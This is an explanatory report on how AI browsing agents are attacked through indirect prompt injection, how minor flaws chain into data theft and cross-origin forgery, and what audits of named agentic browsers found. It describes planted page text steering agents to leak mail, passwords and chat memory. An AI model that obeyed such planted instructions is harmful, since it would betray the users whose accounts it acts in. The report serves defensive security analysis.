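# Security risks of AI browsing agents: how minor flaws combine into exploit chains, and how severity scores treat them

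## How browsing agents work and what an exploit chain is

A browsing agent is a large language model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing and opening addresses. An agentic browser is a web browser with such an agent built in or added as an extension. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as collecting last year's invoices, and the agent carries it out, often in accounts where the user is already signed in. Access to those accounts makes the agent useful, but it also increases the harm an attacker can do. An attacker who fools a chatbot can make it give the user a bad answer, but one who fools a browsing agent may get it to send an email or spend the user's money.

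Browsing agents are new products, and their names change quickly. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced its Comet browser in July 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October (Vardanyan, 2025, *Building Browser Agents*). Comet still exists. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, lists it alongside Dia, another browser with a built-in agent, and notes that Microsoft Edge is adding agent features. OpenAI has discontinued Atlas, and set 9 August 2026 as the day it would stop working (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes the change as a reorganisation, since the ChatGPT desktop app took over Atlas's functions. That app has a built-in browser. OpenAI also offers a browser that runs on its servers and a Chrome extension, which it calls both the ChatGPT extension and the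 Codex extension in its help pages.

Google's agent is auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome. McNeal (2026) reports in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that it was exclusive to the two most expensive subscriptions until December 2026, when Google opened it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. A Google vice president said he had used it to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages. Anthropic's counterpart is an extension that is open to every paid plan and can act without the user approving each step, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Before each action runs, a classifier (a separate automatic check) compares it with the user's request. The extension keeps its name, but its side panel is now a session of Claude Cowork, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now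 Claude Cowork*.

The most important security difference between these products is whose logins the agent uses. The table draws on the pages above, Google's *The new era of browsing*, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* and *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

| Product | Where it browses | Logins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome, auto browse | Chrome | Passwords saved with Google, if the user permits |
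| Claude in Chrome | The user's Chrome | The user's existing logins |
| ChatGPT extension | The user's Chrome | The user's profile, cookies and signed-in sessions |
| ChatGPT built-in browser | The desktop app | Separate from Chrome; the user signs in there |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | OpenAI's servers | Separate from the user's device; the user signs in there |

### One request, step by step

When a user asks the agent to summarise a long newspaper article they have open, the agent follows a sense-plan-act loop, as Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) describe it in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*.

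The loop starts with the harness, the ordinary program code around the model, which converts the page into a screenshot or text that the model can process. Raw page code is unwieldy. In an example from Vardanyan, whose company makes a browser agent, a single form field for a weight in kilograms takes over 100 lines of markup. Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a stripped-down description of the page for screen readers, in which the same field takes a few lines and the input box has a reference number. The harness puts this description into the context, which is all the text and images the model is given when it chooses its next step. The context also includes the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call. Typical tools listed by Mudryi and colleagues open an address, extract content from a page, enter text and submit a form.

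The model acts on the browser only by producing text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs, such as an address or a reference number. Here the article continues on a second page, so the model calls the tool that opens an address.

The harness carries out the call. The browser requests the second page and attaches the newspaper's cookies, small pieces of data that identify a signed-in user to the site. If the article is for subscribers only, it still opens, because this user subscribes. The newspaper's server receives much the same request as if the user had clicked the link, so it cannot easily detect that a model chose it.

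The tool call then returns the text of the second page to the context, and the model chooses its next action. The context now contains the whole article, so the model writes the summary and the loop ends.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that the agent keeps a history of what it has read, so material from one page can stay available after the agent moves to another site.

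### Why text on a page can steer the agent

The user's request, the article and an advertisement beside it carry very different authority, but they all appear in the model's context as text. Older software solved a similar problem by letting programs send a database commands and values separately, so a customer's name that looks like a command is still treated as a name. Language models have no equivalent separation. A model is trained to follow instructions and has to infer from their wording and position which ones count. It usually does this well, but no rule enforces the result.

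Developers can train a model to judge better. Anthropic tested its models with attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Among the attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the later Opus 5, without further safeguards. With Anthropic's filters on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5. These rates are low, but they apply to a particular collection of attacks, and attackers can write new ones. Iqbal quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Vardanyan argues that even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent with access to banking, email and company systems. That is a demanding standard, since people fall for scams too, but an attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages at almost no cost.

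Prompt injection is text that diverts a model from its instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user writes that text, for example to get around a content rule. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The user has done nothing wrong and may see nothing unusual.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, were the first to describe indirect prompt injection in full, and Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *IPI-proxy*, credit them with naming it. At the time, the chatbot Bing Chat could read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when a human reader could not see them. They also listed other routes, such as an email that an assistant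 processes or text that the user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. They compared this to a computer running a stranger's program, because a model that obeys text can end up carrying out instructions when it reads them.

The agent then often commits tool misuse, which means using a permitted tool for an attacker's purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other emails to the attacker. The tools that read and send mail both work correctly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" as a category in its 2026 list for agents. Chen and colleagues note that the list treats indirect injection as a recurring way in for attackers.

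### What an ordinary browser protects

Web pages contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs automatically. Visiting an unknown site therefore means running a stranger's code, and browsers limit the risk with two protections.

A sandbox is a barrier that confines a program to limited resources. A script in a web page can change that page and exchange data over the network, but it cannot freely read the files on the user's disk or start other programs. The same-origin policy separates sites by stopping scripts from one origin from reading another origin's content. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. Browsers apply the policy strictly. In examples from Wang and colleagues, the http and https versions of one page count as different origins, as do addresses with and without "www".

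A user might sign in to a bank in one tab and open an attacker's page in another. A script on the attacker's page can try to fetch the account page, but the browser compares the two origins and withholds the contents. The sandbox stops the script from accessing the bank statements in the user's download folder.

Now suppose this user has a browsing agent that has just paid a bill at the bank, so the account number is in the agent's history. The user next asks it to fill in a form that happens to be on the attacker's page, where planted text asks for the number. If the agent complies, the attacker gets the number, although no script has read anything across origins. The browser detects only that text was entered into a form, just as it would if a person copied something from one tab to another. The same-origin policy has always allowed such copying because the person has decided to do it.

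Wang and colleagues point out that such a leak can happen without an attacker. Pages often embed content from other sites in a frame. If an agent summarises everything visible on a page and then writes the summary into a text box there, it may reveal the embedded site's content to the site hosting the page.

Two older web attacks are useful background to this problem. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page of a trusted site, for instance through a comment field, and the script runs with that site's origin. In cross-site request forgery, the attacker's page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is signed in. The browser includes the user's cookies for that site, so the site may carry out the request, even though the attacker cannot read the reply.

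Websites have good defences against scripting and forgery, but an agent can undo them. Sites defend against scripting by stripping code from whatever visitors submit, but Iqbal observes that instructions planted for an agent are plain sentences, so there is no code to strip. Many sites defend against forgery by putting a secret token in their own forms and rejecting requests that lack it. An agent that fills in the bank's real form also submits the real token, so the site accepts the request. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program like this, which has authority of its own and acts at the direction of someone who lacks it.

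### Flaws, chains and authority

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break a security rule. An exploit is a method or program that uses a vulnerability. Severity is an estimate of how serious a vulnerability is, usually scored from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A CVE is a public identifier for a single software vulnerability that lets vendors, researchers and customers confirm they mean the same flaw.

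An exploit chain combines two or more flaws to cause a harm that none of them causes alone. If an agent sometimes follows text planted on a page, but has no private data and no tools beyond reading, an attacker can do little more than corrupt a summary. If another agent sends data to any site without asking, but never follows planted text, an outsider can't exploit it through a page. An agent with both weaknesses and access to a signed-in mailbox can be made to send private data to a place the attacker can read, which is called exfiltration. A reviewer who looked at each weakness separately could reasonably have called it minor.

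Some links in an exploit chain are software bugs. Mudryi and colleagues examined Browser Use, a popular open-source framework for browsing agents, and found, among other things, a way to bypass its domain check. They also disclosed a CVE. A developer can patch a faulty check, and the flaw is gone once users install the patch.

Other links in an exploit chain are permissions that the agent has by design. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely*, the extension needs permission to read the text of web pages. OpenAI labels access to browser history an "Elevated Risk" in its developer documentation because history entries can enter the agent's context, and a misleading page may then get the agent to copy them elsewhere. Websites can also offer their own tools to the agent in ChatGPT's desktop app. These tools work through the user's signed-in session, and OpenAI's *Using site tools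 in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists exfiltration and prompt injection among the risks. Because these permissions are intended, vendors can't patch them as bugs and can only narrow them, which makes the agent less convenient to use. OpenAI's built-in browser, for example, keeps its logins separate from Chrome's and normally asks before it uses a new website.

Vendors differ in how much they let agents do on their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of deployed agents, gave Comet the highest level of autonomy it recorded. Comet worked without further input once a user had started it, and the survey found no documented containment apart from measures against prompt injection. Google calls Chrome's auto browse feature experimental and, in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, holds users responsible for what the agent does, including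 unexpected purchases.

An agent's authority is part of its design, so it doesn't fit well in a definition of exploit chains based on flaws. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that an attack can do harm by combining actions even when the agent had permission to take each one. In the mailbox example, a vendor might accept a bug report about careless sending but reject one about the agent's access to mail, because users asked for that access. Patching the sending would break this chain, but the agent would still read untrusted text while it had access to the user's mailbox, so the next bug that lets data out would complete a new chain.

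## Threat models: why minor flaws add up

A threat model describes what an attacker controls, what they want and how they could use that control to get it. The security firm Trail of Bits published a useful one for browsing agents in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* in January 2026, after testing several agentic browsers.

The threat model divides the system into four trust zones, and data should move between them only in controlled ways. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers, usually run by another company, host the language model. Each website the user visits is a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including pages and files that an attacker has written.

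Every tool the agent has moves data between these zones. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes of violation:

- Injection: untrusted text enters the context, for example from a web page or a PDF.
- Context in: private data from a website enters the context, as when the agent opens the user's mailbox or reads the browsing history.
- Reverse context in: material from the context changes something on the user's side, as when the agent logs the user in to a site or adds a page to the history.
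- Context out: data from the context leaves in a request to the external network.

Users want most of these movements to happen. An agent can't summarise a web page without taking in text from a stranger, and it can't answer a question about last month's bills without reading private data. Reading private data exposes that data even when no attacker is involved, because whatever enters the agent's context also goes to the company that runs the model.

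### What the combinations do

Trail of Bits built its attacks by combining the violations, and the harm depended on which ones were available.

| Violations combined | Harm demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Injection | False answers |
| Injection, reverse context in | Login to the attacker's account; unwanted entries in the browsing history |
| Injection, context out | Leaked chat; leaked data from the site that displays the planted text |
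| Injection, context in, context out | Data taken from another site where the user is signed in; the user's location |

The false answers were deliberately silly. One agent told its user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, and another answer recommended a company that does not exist. The planted text could also make the agent give a harmless description of the document containing it, so a user who asked for a summary would have noticed nothing wrong.

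In another demonstration, the user asked the agent to summarize a page, and the agent silently logged them in to an account belonging to the attacker. No private data had left the browser at that point. The harm would come later, if the user mistook the account for their own and typed something private into it.

The two kinds of data theft in the table's last rows differ by one step in the exploit chain. An agent that leaks its chat reveals little if the user has only asked about the weather, but if the agent can also read the user's accounts, the same leak exposes whatever those accounts contain. Trail of Bits compares this attack to cross-site request forgery because the agent's requests carry the user's cookies. The comparison somewhat understates the problem, since in ordinary forgery the attacker cannot read the site's reply, but here the agent reads it and passes it to the attacker.

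The attack on Instagram needed only one site. The attacker sent the user a direct message, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent leaked contact names or snippets of other messages. Any site that displays what other people write, including Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, has the same weakness. A defence that isolates sites from each other, such as the extended same-origin policy that Trail of Bits proposes, can't separate the attacker's message from the private messages on the same site, although it can limit where the data goes next.

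An attacker could also combine an injection with an ordinary browser bug to take over the whole browser, because many agentic browsers run on engines that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Trail of Bits did not test that combination. Its demonstrations are good evidence that the combinations it did test worked in real browsers. However, it gave no success rates, and it did not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers can't tell how often the attacks work or which products remain vulnerable.

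### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

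Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then looked for the faulty part, which was surprisingly hard to find. Users had good reasons to name output files in other directories. A special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler a new permission for a different purpose. A reviewer who looked at either change alone could have approved it.

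Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, with no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file could not have the output written there.

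In a browsing agent, the user's logins correspond to the compiler's permission, and the text on a page corresponds to the file name. Tymshare's compiler received the file name as a separate input, so a programmer could have attached the user's authority to it. The agent is worse off because its language model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in one context and has to infer which is which.

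For this reason, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice to reduce the risk and impact, since no measure removes the problem, and to reconsider using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) restates Hardy's point for company security teams: a valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

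### Attack graphs

Hardy's accident involved one permission and one file name. A company network has thousands of such details, and in the 1990s security researchers began using computers to search their combinations. Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998) points out a weakness in the scanners of the time. They compared each machine with a list of known problems and reported what the administrator should fix, but they did not identify linked attacks that could do more harm than the individual ones.

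In an attack graph, each node is a stage of an attack, such as "the attacker has an ordinary user's access to the file server", and each edge is an action that leads to another stage. An attack path is a route from the attacker's starting point to their goal. The proposed program would build the graph from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's skills. Because steps from different known attacks can be combined, the graph may include attacks that nobody has described before.

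*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) formalizes this idea. Each step in an attack has preconditions, which must hold before the attacker can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Flaws add up when the effect of one step supplies a precondition of another. In the paper's example, an attacker uses a flaw in a file-transfer service to make one machine trust another. The flaw gives the attacker no access by itself, but it allows them to log in without a password in the next step.

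Jha and colleagues count that login as an attack step, even though regular users log in all the time, because it takes the attacker closer to the goal. Recent work on AI agents treats permitted actions the same way. *AGATE* (2026) calls a harmful combination of such actions a compositional attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, notes that the partial steps are hard to detect because each looks benign on its own.

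Attack graphs grow quickly. The first example by Jha and colleagues had two target machines and four kinds of attack step. When they added two machines, four more kinds of step, some new vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings, the graph reached 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Security teams had been drawing such graphs by hand. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) reproduces one from Sandia National Laboratories that covered a whiteboard from floor to ceiling.

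Researchers now build these graphs for AI agents. *AgentLens* (2026) represents an agent's components as nodes and searches for paths from outside inputs to security-critical operations. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes ATAG, a framework that extends the older network tool MulVAL to systems of agents. The method works well for the parts of an agent that are ordinary software, where a tool either has access to a file or does not, but less well for the model, which may follow planted text one time and ignore it the next.

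### The arithmetic of a chain

A plain attack graph shows which attacks are possible but not how likely they are. To add likelihood, an analyst assigns each step a probability of success.

In a three-step exploit chain, the agent follows planted text, reads private data, and then sends the data out. If the first step succeeds in 50% of attempts, the second in 80% of the attempts that reach it, and the third in 90% of the attempts that reach it, the whole chain succeeds in 36% of attempts (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36).

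Each uncertain step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds, so a flaw at the end of a long chain may matter less than it seems. Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, give the example of a database that an attacker can reach only through a web server. They put the chance of taking over the web server at 0.2 and the chance of then taking over the database at 0.6. The chance of both is therefore 0.12, even though the database flaw had a severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

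Browsing agents often lack this protection because the later links in the chain are permissions the agent already has. If the design always lets the agent read the mailbox and send messages, each of those links has a probability of 1, so the whole chain has a probability of 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, the same as the injection alone. Someone who rates the injection as minor because it only affects text is in effect rating the theft of the mailbox as minor too.

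Small chances also accumulate over repeated attempts. If an injection works 1% of the time, the chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Both calculations need care because links and attempts are often not independent. Phillips and Swiler also made independence a condition of their path probabilities. Within a chain, one misjudgement by the model can determine the outcome of several links. Suppose an evaluator tests three steps separately and each works half the time. Multiplying gives a 12.5% chance that the whole chain works. But if a model that has accepted the planted text as the user's wish then carries out all three steps, the true chance is 50%. A safeguard can instead lower the true chance below 12.5%, for example a confirmation request that appears only after the agent has read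 something private.

Two attack paths can also share a step. Singhal and Ou extend their example with office workstations, which give an attacker a second route to the database. The route through the web server has a 0.12 chance of success. The route through a workstation has a chance of about 0.43, which they get by multiplying the chances that an employee visits a malicious page (0.8), that the page takes over the machine (0.9) and that the database attack then works (0.6). If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 0.50. Singhal and Ou calculate 0.47 because both routes end with the same attack on the database, and if that attack fails, it fails for both.

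Repeated attempts on an agent are harder to assess because a 1% success rate could mean either that every user runs a 1% risk on every visit, or that one user in a hundred has settings under which the planted text always works and everyone else is immune. In the second case, 100 tries against one randomly chosen user still have only a 1% chance of success. But if the attacker doesn't care which users fall victim, 10,000 visits by 10,000 different users produce an average of 100 victims in either case.

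Attackers also learn from failure. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a test by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. When the attacker could adjust and try again, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Originally, the reported attack success rates for most of those defences were near zero. Vendors can learn too, and block an attack after the first few attempts. The 63% figure is best taken as an illustration of how small chances grow, since a real attacker's hundredth try will rarely resemble the first.

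### Two rules for designers

A defender who can't reliably block the injection link can remove another link instead. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. These match three of the violations in the Trail of Bits model: context in, injection and context out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users to avoid combining all three capabilities.

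Willison distrusts products that promise to filter out attacks instead. Vendors often advertise that these products catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. By the arithmetic above, if 5% of attempts get through and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs only 14 tries for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Willison had collected dozens of data-theft attacks on products from large companies. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route that carried data to the attacker. The model might still follow planted instructions after such a fix, but it could no longer send the data out. This works while one company controls all the tools. Users who connect tools from different makers may again give an agent untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. A single tool can also provide all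 three. GitHub's official connector for AI agents, for example, could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes.

Meta's rule, from October 2025, covers more kinds of harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of the following properties within a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
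- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state here means altering something, such as deleting a file or placing an order. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Willison welcomed the rule because his own trifecta covers only data theft. The table compares how the rule and the trifecta apply to agents that read untrusted content.

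| What else the agent can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private data and send data out | Avoid | Needs supervision | Stolen data |
| Read private data and change state, with no way to send data out | Allowed | Needs supervision | Deleted or altered records |
| Change state or send data out, with no private data | Allowed | Allowed | Spam, unwanted posts |
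| Nothing further | Allowed | Allowed | False answers |

Meta's diagram originally labelled the combination in the third row "safe". Willison objected in an online discussion, under the username simonw, that an agent can do harm without any private data and that an exception for this pair would complicate the rule. Meta changed the diagram and now presents the rule as a minimum standard. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer, the last row, among the "lower consequence outcomes" that the rule does not address. That seems right for a false claim about Gagarin, but a false telephone number for the user's bank could do much more harm.

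Meta gives two examples that resemble browsing agents. A research assistant may visit any page and fill in forms if it runs in a sandboxed browser with none of the user's logins. A travel assistant may search the web and hold the user's personal details, but it needs confirmation before it books or pays, and it may not open URLs it has composed itself. An agent that works in the user's own signed-in browser has all three properties from the start, so it needs supervision under Meta's rule.

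The main dispute is over how much supervision is enough. Anthropic's extension, for example, can rely on its classifier instead of asking the user to approve each step. Whether that counts as reliable validation depends on how often the classifier errs against an attacker who adapts, and Meta wrote its rule because nobody could yet detect prompt injection reliably. Meta acknowledges that human approval can also fail, because a user may confirm a warning blindly.

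The rule also depends on where a session ends. Meta treats a new session as one with a fresh context, which would exclude any text planted earlier. But an agent that saves notes or memories could carry that text into the next session, so two sessions that each satisfy the rule might together contain a complete exploit chain.

### Removing a link

Both rules rely on the fact that a product is zero if any of its factors is zero. A vendor can halve the risk of a given chain by training its model to resist half of the injections that used to work, but completely removing a necessary link ends that chain, however often the injection works.

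The removal has to be complete. Trail of Bits found that it could usually get around restrictions on outgoing requests, because an attacker needs only a narrow channel to leak a name or a short message. A tool that can contact only a few approved sites may still leak data.

Other paths may also remain after a successful fix. Jha and colleagues define a critical set as a group of attack steps that includes at least one step from every path to the goal, so preventing the whole group stops every attack in the graph. Finding the smallest such group is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast on all large graphs. They instead suggest an approximation that repeatedly removes the step appearing in the most combinations an attacker could use, until no path is left.

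Singhal and Ou's example illustrates how much the choice of patch matters. Before any patch, an attacker has a 0.47 chance of taking over the database. Patching the web server lowers this only to 0.43, because the route through the workstations stays open. Patching the workstations lowers it to 0.12. Patching the database flaw lowers it to zero, but the company has to take the database offline for a while, and the web server and workstations remain as exposed as before.

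Browsing agents present the same kind of choice. As a short-term measure, Trail of Bits recommends that vendors run the agent's tools in a separate browser without access to the user's logins or history. The agent can then no longer fetch private data from the user's accounts or log the user's own browser in to an attacker's account. It still reads untrusted pages and makes requests, so the chat can still leak. The measure also makes the agent much less convenient, and Trail of Bits suggests letting users sign in again inside the separate browser when a task requires it. Attackers can then use planted text to reach any account the user signs in to there.

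## Audits of released browsers: which boundaries hold

Trail of Bits did not name the browsers it attacked, so users of Comet or Chrome can't learn from its results what their own browser allows. University of Washington researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven named products in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They assumed that an attacker would eventually get a prompt injection past the model, and asked whether the browser itself would still keep websites apart.

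The researchers tested Brave's Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome (now named Claude in Chrome), Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Comet. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which let it act on pages. They ran all the tests by hand in late January and early February 2026, on the latest stable Mac versions. They chose products people use alongside their ordinary browsing, while signed in to their accounts, and excluded agents meant mainly for automation, such as Amazon's Nova Act.

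### How the audit worked

The questions covered what the agent reads on a page, what it can do there and what it remembers afterwards. To answer them, Roesner and Kohlbrenner built simple web pages about the animals a fictional Alice likes. One page said that she likes cats, and a frame embedded in it said that she likes horses. If the agent mentioned horses when the user asked which animals Alice likes, it had read the frame. The researchers served the frame once from the page's own origin and once from a different one. To check whether the agent saw the same page as the user, they built another page that named pigs or cows depending on a cookie. Every agent saw the user's version.

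To test prompt injection, the researchers asked each agent to take any actions specified on a page that instructed agents to fill in two text fields. This is much easier for the attacker than a real injection, because the user has told the agent to obey the page. The researchers only wanted to know whether an agent would respond to page instructions at all.

The testers recorded a yes if the agent succeeded once. After a failure, they tried at least three more times in new chats. A yes in the table is therefore solid evidence, but a no is weaker, because an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five would still have a 41% chance of failing four times in a row (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

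| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads masked passwords | Types text for the user | Obeyed the test page | Uses past chats in other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission | Yes |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
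| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No | Yes |

None of the products applied the same-origin policy to frames. Agents that read frames read all of them, whatever their origin, and the others read none, not even frames from the page's own site. Copilot read no frames but read every open tab without asking. Comet read a second tab only if it had the same origin as the first, consistent with the same-origin policy.

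Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a password displayed as dots. An agent working only from screenshots couldn't do that, so these two must also have had access to the page's underlying structure. Masking therefore doesn't protect a password from an injection that reaches such an agent while a login form is filled in.

Claude for Chrome was also the only agent that ran new scripts in a page. At the researchers' request, it changed the background colour of a page and of a frame from another origin. An injection that controlled this tool would have much the same effect as cross-site scripting on every site the extension can access. Claude can run scripts because it is an extension with permission to access all sites, whereas the browser makers built the other agents into their products. In an FAQ for users, Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution against Claude for Chrome in particular.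 They also place Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini on the riskier side, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure.

### Limits and refusals

The audit recorded what each agent did, which may differ from what it could do. When an agent leaves a password field empty, an outside observer usually can't tell whether the agent has no tool for typing there or its model declined to use the tool.

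Firefox is the clearest exception. It displays the prompt it sends to the model, which contains the main page's text and nothing from the frames, so text in a frame can't influence the model. Copilot probably has a similar limit, since it consistently answered as if the page had no frames, but the researchers couldn't see what Copilot received. Atlas without Agent Mode was harder to interpret. It sometimes included frame text in its summaries in early experiments, but never in the official tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model had access to the frames but left their text out of its answers, although OpenAI could also have changed the software in between. Asking the agent doesn't settle this, because agents' descriptions of their own workings are unreliable.

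The distinction matters because an attacker can keep rewording a request until a model agrees to it. Claude, Comet and Gemini all declined to follow the test page's instruction, with one refusal citing "security protocols", but the researchers had tried only one naive instruction. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the security firm LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of both Atlas and Comet. Comet's "no" in the table is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a determined attacker.

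A limit in the software doesn't depend on wording, so it protects far better, but only until the vendor adds a feature that removes it. Gemini in Chrome could not type into pages when the researchers began their experiments. Google released auto browse in late January, and Gemini could type into pages by the end of the audit.

### Three attacks

Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe three attacks that the results make possible. They demonstrated only the first from start to finish, and only on Atlas.

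The first is cross-origin data theft. A page from one site embeds a frame from another, and planted text in one gets the agent to copy the other's content into a form the attacker controls. In Atlas's Agent Mode, the attack worked whether the planted text was in the outer page or the frame.

The second direction is more worrying. Many sites with private data block other sites from embedding them in frames, and browsers often withhold the user's cookies from embedded pages, so an attacker who embeds a bank's page may get only a blank box or a login screen. An attacker who places a malicious advertisement on a webmail page has a much better target, because the user's messages are in the page around it. Outside content of this kind is common, and Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of web pages, with a median of 66 on the thousand most popular sites.

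The Atlas demonstration sent content from one origin to a server belonging to another. It used a simplified injection, and OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found the preconditions for data theft but no working injection.

In the second attack, cross-origin action forgery, the agent acts on another site instead of reading from it, for example by submitting a form there. The same four products met the preconditions. In a demonstration with Claude for Chrome, a frame contained an instruction to alter the page around it. Claude asked the user for confirmation and, after the user agreed, used a script to add a line of text to the outer page. This showed that Claude could cross the boundary, but a real attacker would still have to get past the confirmation.

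The third attack, cross-origin chat-memory poisoning, requires no injection. The attacker puts a false statement on a page, the agent reads it, and the statement reappears later when the user is on a different site. For example, an agent might visit a phishing page that imitates the user's bank and gives a false telephone number. Even if the agent recognises the page as fake, when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent's memory may still contain the number but not that the page was fake.

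The researchers observed the behaviour this attack relies on, but didn't carry out the attack. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list seven animals that Alice likes, gathered from different pages and earlier conversations. Atlas sometimes confused which tab information came from. In a University of Washington news article, Roesner said that some agents mixed information from different origins, "likely because they were revising and compressing their memory". The article adds that planted instructions could get mixed in the same way. An agent might refuse an instruction on a Reddit page, then later find it in its memory with no sign of where it came from.

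*Bad Memory*, a later study (July 2026) listed in the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, supports this concern. It found that someone could attack both the current session and future ones by planting instructions in agents' memory files. How well this worked depended on the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

### Is the same-origin policy only as strong as the injection defences?

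Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that in the four riskier products, the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Their claim is about attacks that go through the agent, not about whether the policy still works for scripts, and it is mostly right. If an agent reads every frame and types into any form, those two steps of the exploit chain always work, and only the injection is uncertain.

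The claim is too strong in some respects, because other obstacles remain. Sites can block other pages from loading them in frames. Anthropic blocks its agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Agents also often ask the user for confirmation, which stopped many of the researchers' attempts. However, the researchers cite earlier studies in which users missed warnings or grew tired of them.

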